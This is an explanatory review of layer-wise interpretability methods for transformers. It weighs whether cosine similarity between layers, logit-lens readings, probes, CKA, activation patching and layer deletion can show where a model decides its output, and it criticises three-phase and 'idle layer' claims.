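# Whether hidden-state similarity and logit-lens readings show where a transformer decides its output

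## Layers, hidden states and what it means to decide an output

Layer-wise analysis is a family of methods for studying how a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, arrives at its output. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, from about a dozen in small models to around a hundred in large ones, and each layer produces vectors that researchers can record. Some researchers compare these vectors from one layer to the next, while others convert the vectors from earlier layers into words. Both approaches give a curve over depth, which many papers divide into stages, with early layers handling syntax, middle layers handling meaning, and late layers handling the prediction. Engineers who want to skip unneeded layers or change a model's behaviour by altering its internal computation want to know whether these descriptions are correct. The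 first difficulty is that "deciding" an output can refer to at least four different measurements.

### One prompt through the network

A competent model continues the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Most language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the example that *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) traces, "Needle" becomes two tokens, "Need" and "le". An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. From then on, the model holds one vector per token position, and the vector at a position after a given layer is the hidden state.

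Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes a weight for every earlier position and brings in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, or small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the hidden state; each adds its output to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

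h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where h(l) is the hidden state at layer l and F is everything that layer adds. Every layer has its own F, and through attention F also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out.

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. Whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. This is why researchers can recover so much from a hidden state. It also means that information can be in the stream long before or long after any layer uses it.

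After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Only the last position, here "of", supplies the prediction for the next token, and in the traced example "Seattle" received a probability of 0.923. Because every layer only adds, the whole calculation can start from any layer l:

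scores = unembedding × norm[ h(l) + F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(L−1)) ]

with L the number of layers. A researcher who examines h(l) has the first term in the bracket. The other terms are still to come, and any conclusion about the output rests on an assumption about them. At the very bottom the assumption is plainly false. With no layers at all, the last position would hold nothing but the token "of", and the best possible prediction would be whatever most often follows "of" in the training text.

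### Four versions of the question

Asking where the model decides on "Seattle" can mean any of the following.

1. At which layer does the hidden state stop changing much? The usual measure is the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers, h(l)·h(l+1) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+1)‖), the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.
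2. At which layer does the answer become decodable? "Decodable" means that some reader can recover it from the hidden state, whether the reader is a trained classifier or the model's own unembedding applied early, a technique known as the logit lens.
3. At which layer does the top token stop changing? This is saturation: from that layer on, the highest-scoring token that a lens reads is the one the model finally outputs.
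4. At which layer does an intervention change the output? Here the researcher alters the hidden state, lets the remaining layers run and looks at what comes out.

The cosine similarity between successive hidden states is high when the next term in the sum above is small or points the same way as the sum so far. Saturation means that the remaining terms leave the top-scoring word in place. Either can occur without the other. For example, a hidden state could be four numbers, (10, 0, 1.0, 0.9), in a model that scores "Seattle" by the third number and "Portland" by the fourth. A layer that adds (0, 0, −0.1, 0.2) puts "Portland" on top, although the cosine similarity between the states before and after is above 0.999. A layer that adds (0, 10, 0, 0) lowers the cosine to 0.71 but leaves "Seattle" exactly as far ahead as before. The same can happen in real hidden states, which have thousands of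 entries, because the cosine gives no special weight to the directions that separate one candidate word from another.

Decodability and saturation differ because later layers can overwrite what an earlier one produced. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents lens methods to non-experts, warns that a token that ranks highest at layer 10 can be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that later layers replace roughly 60–80% of the top-ranked tokens read from early layers.

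### Probing, ablation, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier, often a single linear map, that a researcher trains to predict some property from the hidden states of one layer. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from that layer, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a probe may pick up a merely correlated feature, and that a hidden state can contain leftover information that no later layer uses.

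Ablation removes a layer, a component or a single direction in the hidden state, for instance by setting it to zero, and measures how the output changes. If performance drops, the model needed the missing part for that task. If performance stays the same, either the part wasn't contributing or the rest of the network compensated for its removal.

Probing and ablation can give conflicting evidence about whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a probe recovered nesting depth from the residual stream with a correlation of 0.67, yet removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Further interventions, on the vectors from which attention computes its weights, indicated that these directions do help steer attention in layer 1. A null result from ablation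 therefore applies only to the specific ablation performed and the task score used.

Patching replaces all or part of a hidden state with the corresponding values from another run, then lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The effect is the difference in some score, such as the probability of "Seattle", between the runs with and without the replacement. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction matters because putting a state from an intact prompt into a damaged one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary.

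Steering adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs, with a multiplier that sets the strength. A common way to compute the vector is to subtract the average hidden state on prompts that show an unwanted behaviour from the average on prompts that show the wanted one. If the output shifts as intended, the vector's direction has a causal effect on the output, but the vector may act through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

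### A layer and a token position

The hidden states for one prompt form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token position. "Layer 15" refers to a whole row, and different things can happen at different positions in it.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching called causal tracing, mostly on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. They ran each factual prompt three times: once normally, once with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), and once with the same noise but one hidden state restored to its clean value. Averaged over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the hidden state at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states at the last token of the prompt, in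 the final layers, also had strong effects.

This evidence suggests that the model assembles what it knows about the Space Needle at "le", about a third of the way up its layers, and that attention later carries the relevant part to "of". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested this transfer by blocking attention from the last position to the subject tokens. Blocking it in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the prediction by up to 60%. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two regions in every text-only language model it examined. The part of the layer that does the early work varies more between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) traces this work to MLPs in most GPT models and to attention in most Qwen models.

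The answer to the fourth version of the question can reverse depending on which token position is patched. Patching the last token has more effect at later layers, and at the final layer it must succeed because no further layers follow. At the subject token, the effect shrinks with depth because attention has already copied the information to other positions. A single "layer at which interventions work" therefore exists only for a given position. Researchers who trace MLP outputs also usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, ten in the Space Needle example, so a peak in such a trace marks a range of layers rather than a single one.

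### A case where the measurements come apart

*In-Context Fixation* (2026), a study of classification from a few worked examples, follows Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, on prompts whose example labels override the correct answer. The logit lens found the correct answer in about 100% of cases at layers 9 to 11, but in 0% by layer 14. Dating the decision by when an answer first becomes decodable would therefore place it at layer 9 and identify the wrong output, since the eventual output appeared after the override. Patching had its largest single-layer effect at layer 14, but that layer alone recovered only 6.7% of the gap between these prompts and a control condition. The five most effective layers together recovered 89.2%, so the causal effect was spread over several layers.

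The gap can be much wider in a large model. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of conversations between research partners at four levels of expertise. Nobody in the dialogues states a level, so the model has to infer it. A probe for the partner's level was most accurate at layer 8 (0.79, where chance is 0.25) and fell to near chance by layer 40. But patching in the difference between two dialogues at layer 8 had almost no effect on a readout at the last layer (0.01, where 1 means full transfer), while doing so at layer 36 had an effect of 0.86.

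The study covers only one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, and its readout is a probe applied at a depth where probes for this property do little better than chance. But a measure that used no probe, comparing final-layer states with and without the patch, rose over much the same layers, and late patches changed about a third of the five most probable next tokens. It seems well supported that early decodability need not mean early influence, but the exact layer numbers are less certain.

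"Output" also needs a definition. A model that reasons in writing before it answers produces hundreds of tokens, and a hidden state may determine the next token without determining the final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an exploratory test in Qwen3.5-4B that replaced the layer-20 state just before the model mentioned one candidate answer. The swap often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no swap. The paper draws no causal conclusion, because the planned experiment had failed its own check of the method: steering towards a different answer changed none of 400 items.

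### From a curve to a stage label

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measured the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers in three small models and divided the curve into phases of encoding, elaboration and output preparation. They computed one number per layer, from hidden states that they generally averaged over all token positions. A name like "elaboration" implies that these layers do a certain kind of work, that the layers on either side do less of it, and that the boundaries would hold for other prompts. Cosine similarity does not establish any of this, and averaging over positions removes the difference between "le" and "of" that the Space Needle account depends on. The effects vanished in controls with shuffled layers and untrained weights, which ties the curve to what the models learned in training but does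 not show what the layers in each phase are doing.

People make a similar jump when they label layers from probe results. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of work on syntax in language models, notes that studies typically find syntactic information to be stronger in the middle layers but not exclusive to them. Calling those layers "syntactic" suggests that they alone handle syntax, when the finding is only a difference of degree.

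A stage label can be tested when it predicts what an intervention will do. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises work in which researchers deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones to test a four-stage account. Gupta and colleagues tested a narrower claim, that a model answering a multiple-choice question first brings the valid options (A, B, C, D) to the top of its ranking and only later chooses among them. They took the hidden state at the answer position from a sentiment question, whose valid answers are "positive" and "negative", and patched it into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. When they patched early layers, the model still answered with a letter. When they patched layers past a transition point, it answered "positive" or "negative". The transition fell close to where their lens readings had placed it, which is good evidence for a boundary. Their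 name for the second phase, "option-reasoning", is less well supported, because the patching shows that the set of options is in place by then but not how the model picks one.

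## Cosine similarity between neighbouring layers and the three-phase claim

Pandey and colleagues inferred their three phases from the cosine similarity between the token-averaged hidden states h(l) and h(l+1), starting from the token embeddings at l = 0. They interpreted a sharp drop in similarity as marking a layer where the computation changes.

The models were GPT-2 Small (12 layers), TinyLlama-1.1B (22 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers). The 150 short prompts fell into five families of 30: single concepts such as "eagle" or "grief", variations on a phrase ("cat", "a small cat"), analogies, multi-step reasoning, and ambiguous words such as "bank". In GPT-2 the cosines fell into these ranges:

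| Phase | Share of depth | Values of l in GPT-2 | Cosine in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | first quarter | 0–3 | 0.35–0.55 |
| Elaboration | middle half | 4–9 | 0.70–0.85 |
| Output preparation | last quarter | 10–11 | 0.60–0.70 |

Under the three-phase claim, cosine similarity between neighbouring layers is low at the start because the model is rapidly building up context, stays stable in the middle while the model does most of its processing of meaning, and drops modestly at the end as the model shifts towards the output vocabulary.

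Only one of the paper's four controls is a useful test of this curve. Shuffling the category labels cannot affect the curve because the formula uses no labels, and redrawing the plots with three projection methods cannot affect it because the cosines are computed from the full vectors. Shuffling the order of the layers would break up any smooth curve, whether or not it had phases. In the remaining control, the prompts were run through an untrained model of the same architecture, and the cosine stayed above 0.92 at every layer. This links the lower values to training, but it is also evidence against treating a high cosine as a sign that the model has reached a decision, since the cosine is high even in a model that has learned nothing.

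### Boundaries at one quarter and three quarters

Pandey and colleagues describe the phase boundaries as consistent across all three models. They define the boundaries as one quarter and three quarters of the number of layers, rounded down, which gives layers 3 and 9 in GPT-2, 5 and 16 in TinyLlama, and 7 and 21 in Qwen2.5. They describe no procedure for estimating the boundaries from the curves, so the agreement follows from the definition and would appear in any model. A proper test would fit breakpoints to each model's curve separately, then check whether two breakpoints describe the curve better than one or none.

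The GPT-2 numbers may still support part of the three-phase claim. The ranges for the first and second phases don't overlap, so the curve does change at around a quarter of the depth. The evidence for a third phase is weaker, because it consists of only two cosines and its range meets that of the second phase at 0.70. The paper gives no ranges for TinyLlama or Qwen2.5. Its discussion also places a sharp drop in similarity at roughly 20–45% of depth, but in the results most of that stretch falls in the stable phase.

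One figure's caption makes it unclear which of the paper's plots show measurements from the models. The figure does not show the cosine curve. It plots how far the hidden states for two senses of an ambiguous word ("river bank" and "savings bank") move apart with depth, and its caption gives a 6.5-fold separation "in mock data". The text reports a 5.6-fold separation for GPT-2, from 0.11 to 0.67, although the ratio of those two means is about 6.1.

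Pandey and colleagues concede that all their findings are observational, and they name activation patching as the natural next step. They still recommend intervening in the middle phase to change meaning and in the last phase to change output words. These recommendations rest on causal claims that none of their experiments tested.

### A small turn that changes the answer

Even carefully estimated phases would leave open how the cosine relates to the output, since, as with "Seattle" and "Portland", a small turn can change the top token and a large one can leave it in place. An example with three coordinates shows where the mismatch comes from. Let h = (10, 1, 0), in a model that scores token A by the second coordinate and token B by the third. A leads by 1 to 0. The next layer adds (0, 0, 2), which gives (10, 1, 2), and now B leads by 2 to 1. The cosine between the two states is

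(100 + 1 + 0) / (√101 × √105) ≈ 0.98

Now start from (1, 2, 0) and let a layer add (8, 0, 0), giving (9, 2, 0). The cosine is

(9 + 4 + 0) / (√5 × √85) ≈ 0.63

although A leads by 2 to 0 both before and after. A final normalisation that divides every coordinate by the same number would shrink A's lead in the second state but could not reverse the order.

The first coordinate causes both results. It does not affect either token's score, but it accounts for nearly all the length of (10, 1, 0) and all the change in the second case. Without it, the two cosines become 0.45 and 1, and the layer that changed the answer is the one with the low similarity.

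Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. For any set of distinct inputs, they can construct a decoder-only transformer that answers every item correctly, but where removing the layer that rotates the hidden states least makes every answer wrong. That rotation can be arbitrarily small. The construction needs later layers that amplify the small change, and coordinates that don't affect the answer, where the other layers can make large changes.

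Trained models show the same effect to a lesser degree. In OLMo, layer 16 barely turns the hidden state, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues also correlated each layer's average turn with the accuracy lost when they removed that layer. The strength of the correlation was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Cosine similarity therefore gives some indication of which layers a task needs, but not enough to justify calling a layer "idle", as *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) does for certain layers with similarities above 95%.

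### What raises and lowers the cosine

Much of the curve's shape follows from the residual sum. If the vector F that a layer adds stands at a right angle to the hidden state h, the cosine between the old and new states depends only on lengths:

cosine = ‖h‖ / ‖h + F‖ = 1 / √(1 + r²), where r = ‖F‖ / ‖h‖

When a layer's update is perpendicular to the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the states before and after it depends only on the update's length relative to the existing state, not on its content. An update a fifth as long as the state gives a cosine of 0.98, one half as long gives 0.89, and one of equal length gives 0.71. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found updates to be nearly perpendicular to the residual stream at all depths in eight models, so this relationship should be a fair approximation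 for single tokens.

Hidden states also get longer with depth. Suppose every layer adds an update of the same length, at a right angle to everything before it. The cosine between the states after l and l + 1 layers is then √(l/(l+1)), which is 0.71 after one layer, 0.95 after ten and 0.98 after 24. This rise could be mistaken for the computation settling down, even though every layer adds the same amount. In real models the updates can grow too. According to *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, hidden states in GPT-2 XL get about 4.5% longer with each layer. If the updates were perpendicular, steady growth at that rate would keep the cosine at about 0.96, even as the updates became roughly eight times longer over the model's 48 layers.

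A few very large coordinates can distort the cosine, as the first coordinate did in the example. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributed to the cosine between the hidden states of random pairs of tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates supplied 97% of the average cosine. Cosines computed without those three explained only 23% of the variation in the original cosines, so different pairs of tokens now counted as similar. At the embedding layer, the same measure was above 99%, so the distortion develops inside the network. Timkey and van Schijndel also set coordinates to zero one at a time and found that the model's predictions did not depend mainly on the coordinates that dominated the cosine.

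These coordinates are far from zero for most tokens, so the hidden states of unrelated words point in much the same direction. Researchers call this anisotropy and measure it as the average cosine between random pairs of tokens, which was 0.885 in GPT-2's last layer. A direction that all tokens share doesn't distinguish prompts, but it raises every cosine. The residual stream carries this direction forward, so it also raises the cosine between neighbouring layers. Timkey and van Schijndel propose standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, similarities between words matched human judgements more closely. Pandey and colleagues' formula includes no such correction.

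Some individual tokens have far more extreme values. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, describe massive activations as exceptionally large magnitudes in a few coordinates, and trace them to an MLP where one input coordinate acts as a switch. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that they typically appear in early layers, for instance at the first token of a GPT model, and that the residual stream then carries them through the network. In Qwen3-4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the affected token's hidden state keeps nearly the same length and direction across the middle layers, whatever the input. The token's cosine similarity between neighbouring middle layers is therefore close to 1 regardless of the prompt.

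Averaging over tokens can spread this effect to the whole curve. Suppose one token in ten has a hidden state a hundred times as long as the others, and it stays the same from one layer to the next. The averages at the two layers then have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even if the other nine hidden states all rotate together by 90 degrees. But the average would change direction sharply at the layer where the massive activation first appears. A curve that starts low and then stabilises could therefore partly reflect one token's hidden state becoming very large. A curve that excludes the first token could rule this out, but Pandey and colleagues don't show one.

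Averages can also hide change when no token is an outlier, because the mean can stay the same when two tokens move in opposite directions. Hinostroza and colleagues avoided both problems by computing a cosine for each token and then averaging the cosines. This average is still an indirect guide to the next token, because the last position contributes only a fifth to a fifteenth of it in prompts of 5 to 15 tokens.

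### CKA and its reliability

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities between inputs instead of the direction of each vector. A researcher records the hidden states of n inputs at two layers as the rows of two matrices, X and Y, and subtracts the mean of each column. The product K = XXᵀ is then an n × n table with one dot product for every pair of inputs, and L = YYᵀ is the same table for the other layer. Linear CKA, the usual version, is the cosine between the two tables:

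CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all the hidden states, or scaling them by the same factor, leaves it unchanged, and subtracting the column means removes any constant direction that all inputs share. CKA has a good record at the task that made it popular. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) recounts that it reliably matched corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, where several other measures failed.

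If a layer applied the same 90-degree rotation to every hidden state, the cosine similarity between its input and output could be 0 while their CKA was 1. The unembedding would not rotate with the states, so the logit lens could give quite different tokens before and after the layer. A high CKA therefore doesn't show that the prediction has stopped changing either.

CKA is also sensitive to changes that have no effect on what a network does. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some hidden states stay in place and the rest all move the same distance in one direction. As that distance grows, the CKA between the original and the altered set approaches

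ρ/(1−ρ) × ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² × √D

Here ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place, m is their mean hidden state, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the original states, and D estimates how many dimensions the states effectively occupy. CKA subtracts the means, so the score is the same whichever of the two parts moved. The formula therefore also covers a single outlier, with ρ = 1/n. With tens of thousands of inputs, the first factor is tiny, so one displaced point can bring the score close to zero.

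They confirmed this in an image classifier. Moving one class of hidden states away from the others, without crossing the boundaries between classes, lowered CKA to about 0. Yet a single linear classifier still sorted the original and altered states with over 90% accuracy. Moving the hidden state of just one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA drastically, though it had to be moved farther. High scores could also mislead, since the early layers of a trained network and an untrained one had relatively high CKA although their filters looked nothing alike.

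Davari and colleagues then trained a network to produce CKA values of their choice while keeping its outputs close to the original. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. They also made the map of similarities between layers resemble a Christmas tree, with little loss of accuracy.

These networks were optimised to manipulate CKA, and Davari and colleagues write that they do not intend to cast doubt on the measure in general. They found that the optimisation had raised the scores by pushing some images from one class far away from everything else. However, such outliers also occur without manipulation. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced a block of seemingly similar late layers in large networks to a few dominant inputs. In a language model, a token with massive activations could have the same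 effect when the rows of X are tokens.

### When similar hidden states do different things

Hidden states and outputs can vary independently, whichever similarity measure is used. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for networks with two linear layers, which compute W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. But it changes the hidden states from h to Qh, which can change how similar the hidden states for different inputs are. Conversely, changing only W₂ can change the outputs while the hidden states stay the same. Nonlinear networks also allow hidden states to vary widely without changing predictions. In one trained on handwritten digits, Braun and colleagues rearranged the hidden states of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the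 predicted class of any training image.

A transformer has less freedom than this, because its residual connections pass each hidden state on unaltered, so Q cannot be inserted at one layer alone. They also added hidden neurons whose outputs the rest of the network did not use, which changed the hidden states but not the function. This manipulation carries over to transformers more easily, since a layer could write into directions that later layers do not use. That would lower the cosine similarity and affect the output only through the normalisation.

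Braun and colleagues also found a condition under which similarity does track function. Among their linear networks, those least sensitive to small random changes in their weights all share one pattern of similarities between inputs, which the task and its data determine. Networks that were robust to noisy inputs or performed well on new data did not necessarily share a pattern. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods which favour small weights push networks towards the shared pattern. If so, similarity may often be informative in practice, but this depends on an assumption about training that a similarity score cannot verify.

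Ordinary training can also make one feature more prominent than another in a network's hidden states, even when the network computes both equally well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to report two features of its input, an easy one (a linear function) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). The network reported both perfectly on new data, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. In a similarity analysis, the network therefore looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other. The gap in variance came partly from the order of learning, since it narrowed when the network learned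 the hard feature first.

Lampinen and colleagues compared whole networks rather than neighbouring layers, but their findings extend fairly directly to a layer curve. A layer that adds an easy feature might change the hidden state's direction a lot, while a layer that resolves a hard distinction might barely change it. Interventions only partly solve this problem. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same variance-driven methods, so they may confirm that the easy feature matters and never find the hard one.

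### A different set of three phases

Lombardo and colleagues also divide the forward pass into three phases, but they measure something closer to the prediction. They trained a lens for each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The lens maps the hidden state h to h + Ah + b so that the unembedding gives approximately the model's final prediction. They found the directions in h on which the matrix A acts most strongly and scored their similarity to those at the next layer, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The score rises over the early layers, stays roughly level, and falls towards the end.

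They call the three parts seeding, hoisting and convergence. In their interpretation, the layers place many candidate tokens in the residual stream during seeding, one candidate gradually rises above the others during hoisting, and the layers write that candidate in a form the unembedding can decode during convergence. On average, the phases took up 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the depth.

Lombardo and colleagues computed these boundaries from the data. They smoothed each curve, drew a straight line from its start to its midpoint, and took the layer where the curve lay farthest from the line, then repeated this from the midpoint to the end. The positions were fairly stable when they varied how many directions they kept. But the procedure returns exactly one boundary in each half of the network for any curve, so it cannot show that there are two transitions. They justify the choice by showing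 that curves with a single peak fit well, but a smooth curve with one peak needs no sharp boundaries. The lens's accuracy at predicting the final token also rises continuously through all three phases, with no jump at either boundary.

The third phase has the best independent support. Applying the unembedding directly, without a trained lens, ranked the final output token first in about 1% of cases in the first phase, 3–10% in the second and 30–50% in the third. The updates also grew by up to a factor of ten in the third phase. The falling similarity score is weaker evidence. Hidden states near the end need little correction, so the correction A should shrink towards zero, which may make its strongest directions harder to estimate.

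The two accounts differ on how the phases grow as models get deeper. If the boundaries lie at one quarter and three quarters of depth, every four extra layers add one layer to the first phase, two to the second and one to the third. Lombardo and colleagues found that the second phase takes a larger share. In Qwen2.5, each extra layer added about 0.11 layers to the first phase, 0.89 to the second and none to the third, and in OLMo2 the figures were 0.26, 0.62 and 0.11. The papers measure different quantities, so both could be right about their own curves, but then neither replicates the other's three-phase finding. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation, too, rests on correlations. Both papers include Qwen2.5-1.5B, and neither reports an intervention at its proposed boundaries.

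## What deleting and swapping layers shows about stages

If a layer barely changes the direction of the hidden state, the model might manage without it. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, tested this by deleting such layers. They ran text from a collection of books through each model and gave every layer a Block Influence score, based on the cosine similarity between its input and output:

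BI(l) = 1 − average over tokens of cos( h(l), h(l+1) )

The researchers then deleted the lowest-scoring layers without retraining the model. The hidden state from below each gap went straight into the layer above it.

Four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters kept 85–92% of their average score on 13 benchmarks after about a quarter of their layers were deleted. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama2-13B scored 55.0% with all 40 layers. With 10 layers deleted, it scored 52.2% according to the paper's introduction, or 54.7% according to its main results.

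Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers. For each block size, they chose the position that gave the smallest angle between the hidden states entering and leaving the block, measured at the last token. They then usually fine-tuned the model briefly on web text, a step they call healing. As they removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped sharply to about 25%, the accuracy of guessing among four answers. The drop came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models.

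Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last one, without measuring similarity. Before healing, this quickly ruined the model, but after healing the model did about as well as one pruned by similarity. The researchers conclude that healing repairs the mismatch at the cut and does not add new knowledge. But a healed model shows what the remaining layers can do after more training, so it leaves open what the deleted layers did before.

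### The abilities that failed first

The average scores in *ShortGPT* hide some severe losses. After losing 27% of its parameters, Llama2-7B kept 86% of its average score, but its score on the summarisation benchmark XSum fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Baichuan2-7B's XSum score fell from 20.8 to 0.04. The 13-billion-parameter versions of both models kept 60–75% of their XSum scores. Because XSum was one of 13 benchmarks, its near-total loss lowered Llama2-7B's average of 47.8 by only 1.4 points. Scores on some other benchmarks had little room to fall because the intact model was already at chance, with 33% on CMNLI, which has three possible answers, and 50% on WSC, which has two.

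Multiple-choice accuracy can also persist when a model becomes much worse at predicting text. In a compressed version of Llama2-7B, deleting 27% of the layers left MMLU accuracy at about 43%, but perplexity rose from 8 to 41. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. To answer an MMLU question correctly, the model only has to rank the right letter above three others.

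Men and colleagues suspect that text generation suffers most because errors accumulate from token to token. Gromov and colleagues found evidence that this is not the full explanation. When Llama-2-70B wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy stayed flat over a range of deletions. But any amount of deletion lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, where the model only has to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. They suggest that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge. However, HellaSwag results depend on the probability the model assigns to each continuation, so part of that drop may reflect worse text prediction.

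### Layers with the label "idle"

*ShortGPT* treats similar layers as less important, and *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* goes further by calling them idle. It applies a similarity cutoff of 0.94, slightly below the 95% in its description. In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, the idle layers are 20–29 or 22–29, depending on the dataset. The 28-layer Qwen2-7B has no idle layers on three of the four datasets, and only layers 24 and 25 are idle on the fourth.

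The paper's main test doesn't delete these layers but rounds the weights of one group to 4-bit precision and leaves the rest alone. On ProofWriter, a logic dataset, Llama-3-8B scored 45.0% with the "idle" layers rounded and 42.4% with the "active" layers rounded. But accuracy varied by 1.5 to 2 points between runs, and the active group had 18 layers to the idle group's 10, so rounding it made more of the network imprecise. The idle layers do seem to tolerate rounding, but they could still be necessary. Fine-tuning only the idle layers raised GSM8K accuracy from 50.0% to 65.2%, which shows that they can affect the answer after training, but not that they did before. The evidence supports calling these layers similar, or perhaps tolerant of rounding, but it doesn't show that they are idle.

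There is better evidence that some attention heads are idle than that whole layers are. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part, and some of them direct most of their attention to the start token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing these heads changed accuracy little, while removing other heads sometimes lowered it. These heads are concentrated in deeper layers, which may be one reason those layers look redundant. But each of these layers also has an MLP and often other heads, so having some idle heads does not make the whole layer idle.

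*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a small update doesn't necessarily mean a layer is doing little. The study examined the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten GSM8K problems. From around the middle of the network, each layer's update became much smaller relative to the hidden state, except in the last few layers. The updates also changed direction at about the same depth. In much of the first half, they tended to point against the existing hidden state, partly erasing it, while in the second half they tended to reinforce it.

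They then skipped one layer s at a time and measured how much this changed the update of every later layer l:

D(s, l) = ‖ [h(l+1) − h(l)] − [h̄(l+1) − h̄(l)] ‖ / ‖ h(l+1) − h(l) ‖

The bars mark hidden states from the run with the skipped layer. D is 0 if layer l adds the same update it would have added without the skip, and 1 if the change in its update is as large as the original update. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but it changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. This is possible because the residual stream carries each update to the unembedding even if no later layer responds to it.

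In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier token positions and measured the effect at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the top. Late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction for the current token without computing much that later tokens reuse. Logit-lens readings are consistent with this, since the lens's top five tokens start to match the model's final top five at about the depth where the effect on later tokens disappears.

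Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems make use of deeper layers. They computed an average layer number, weighted by how strongly each layer affected computation at later positions. This average did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. The idle-layer paper assumes instead that harder tasks leave fewer layers idle.

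### Four proposed stages

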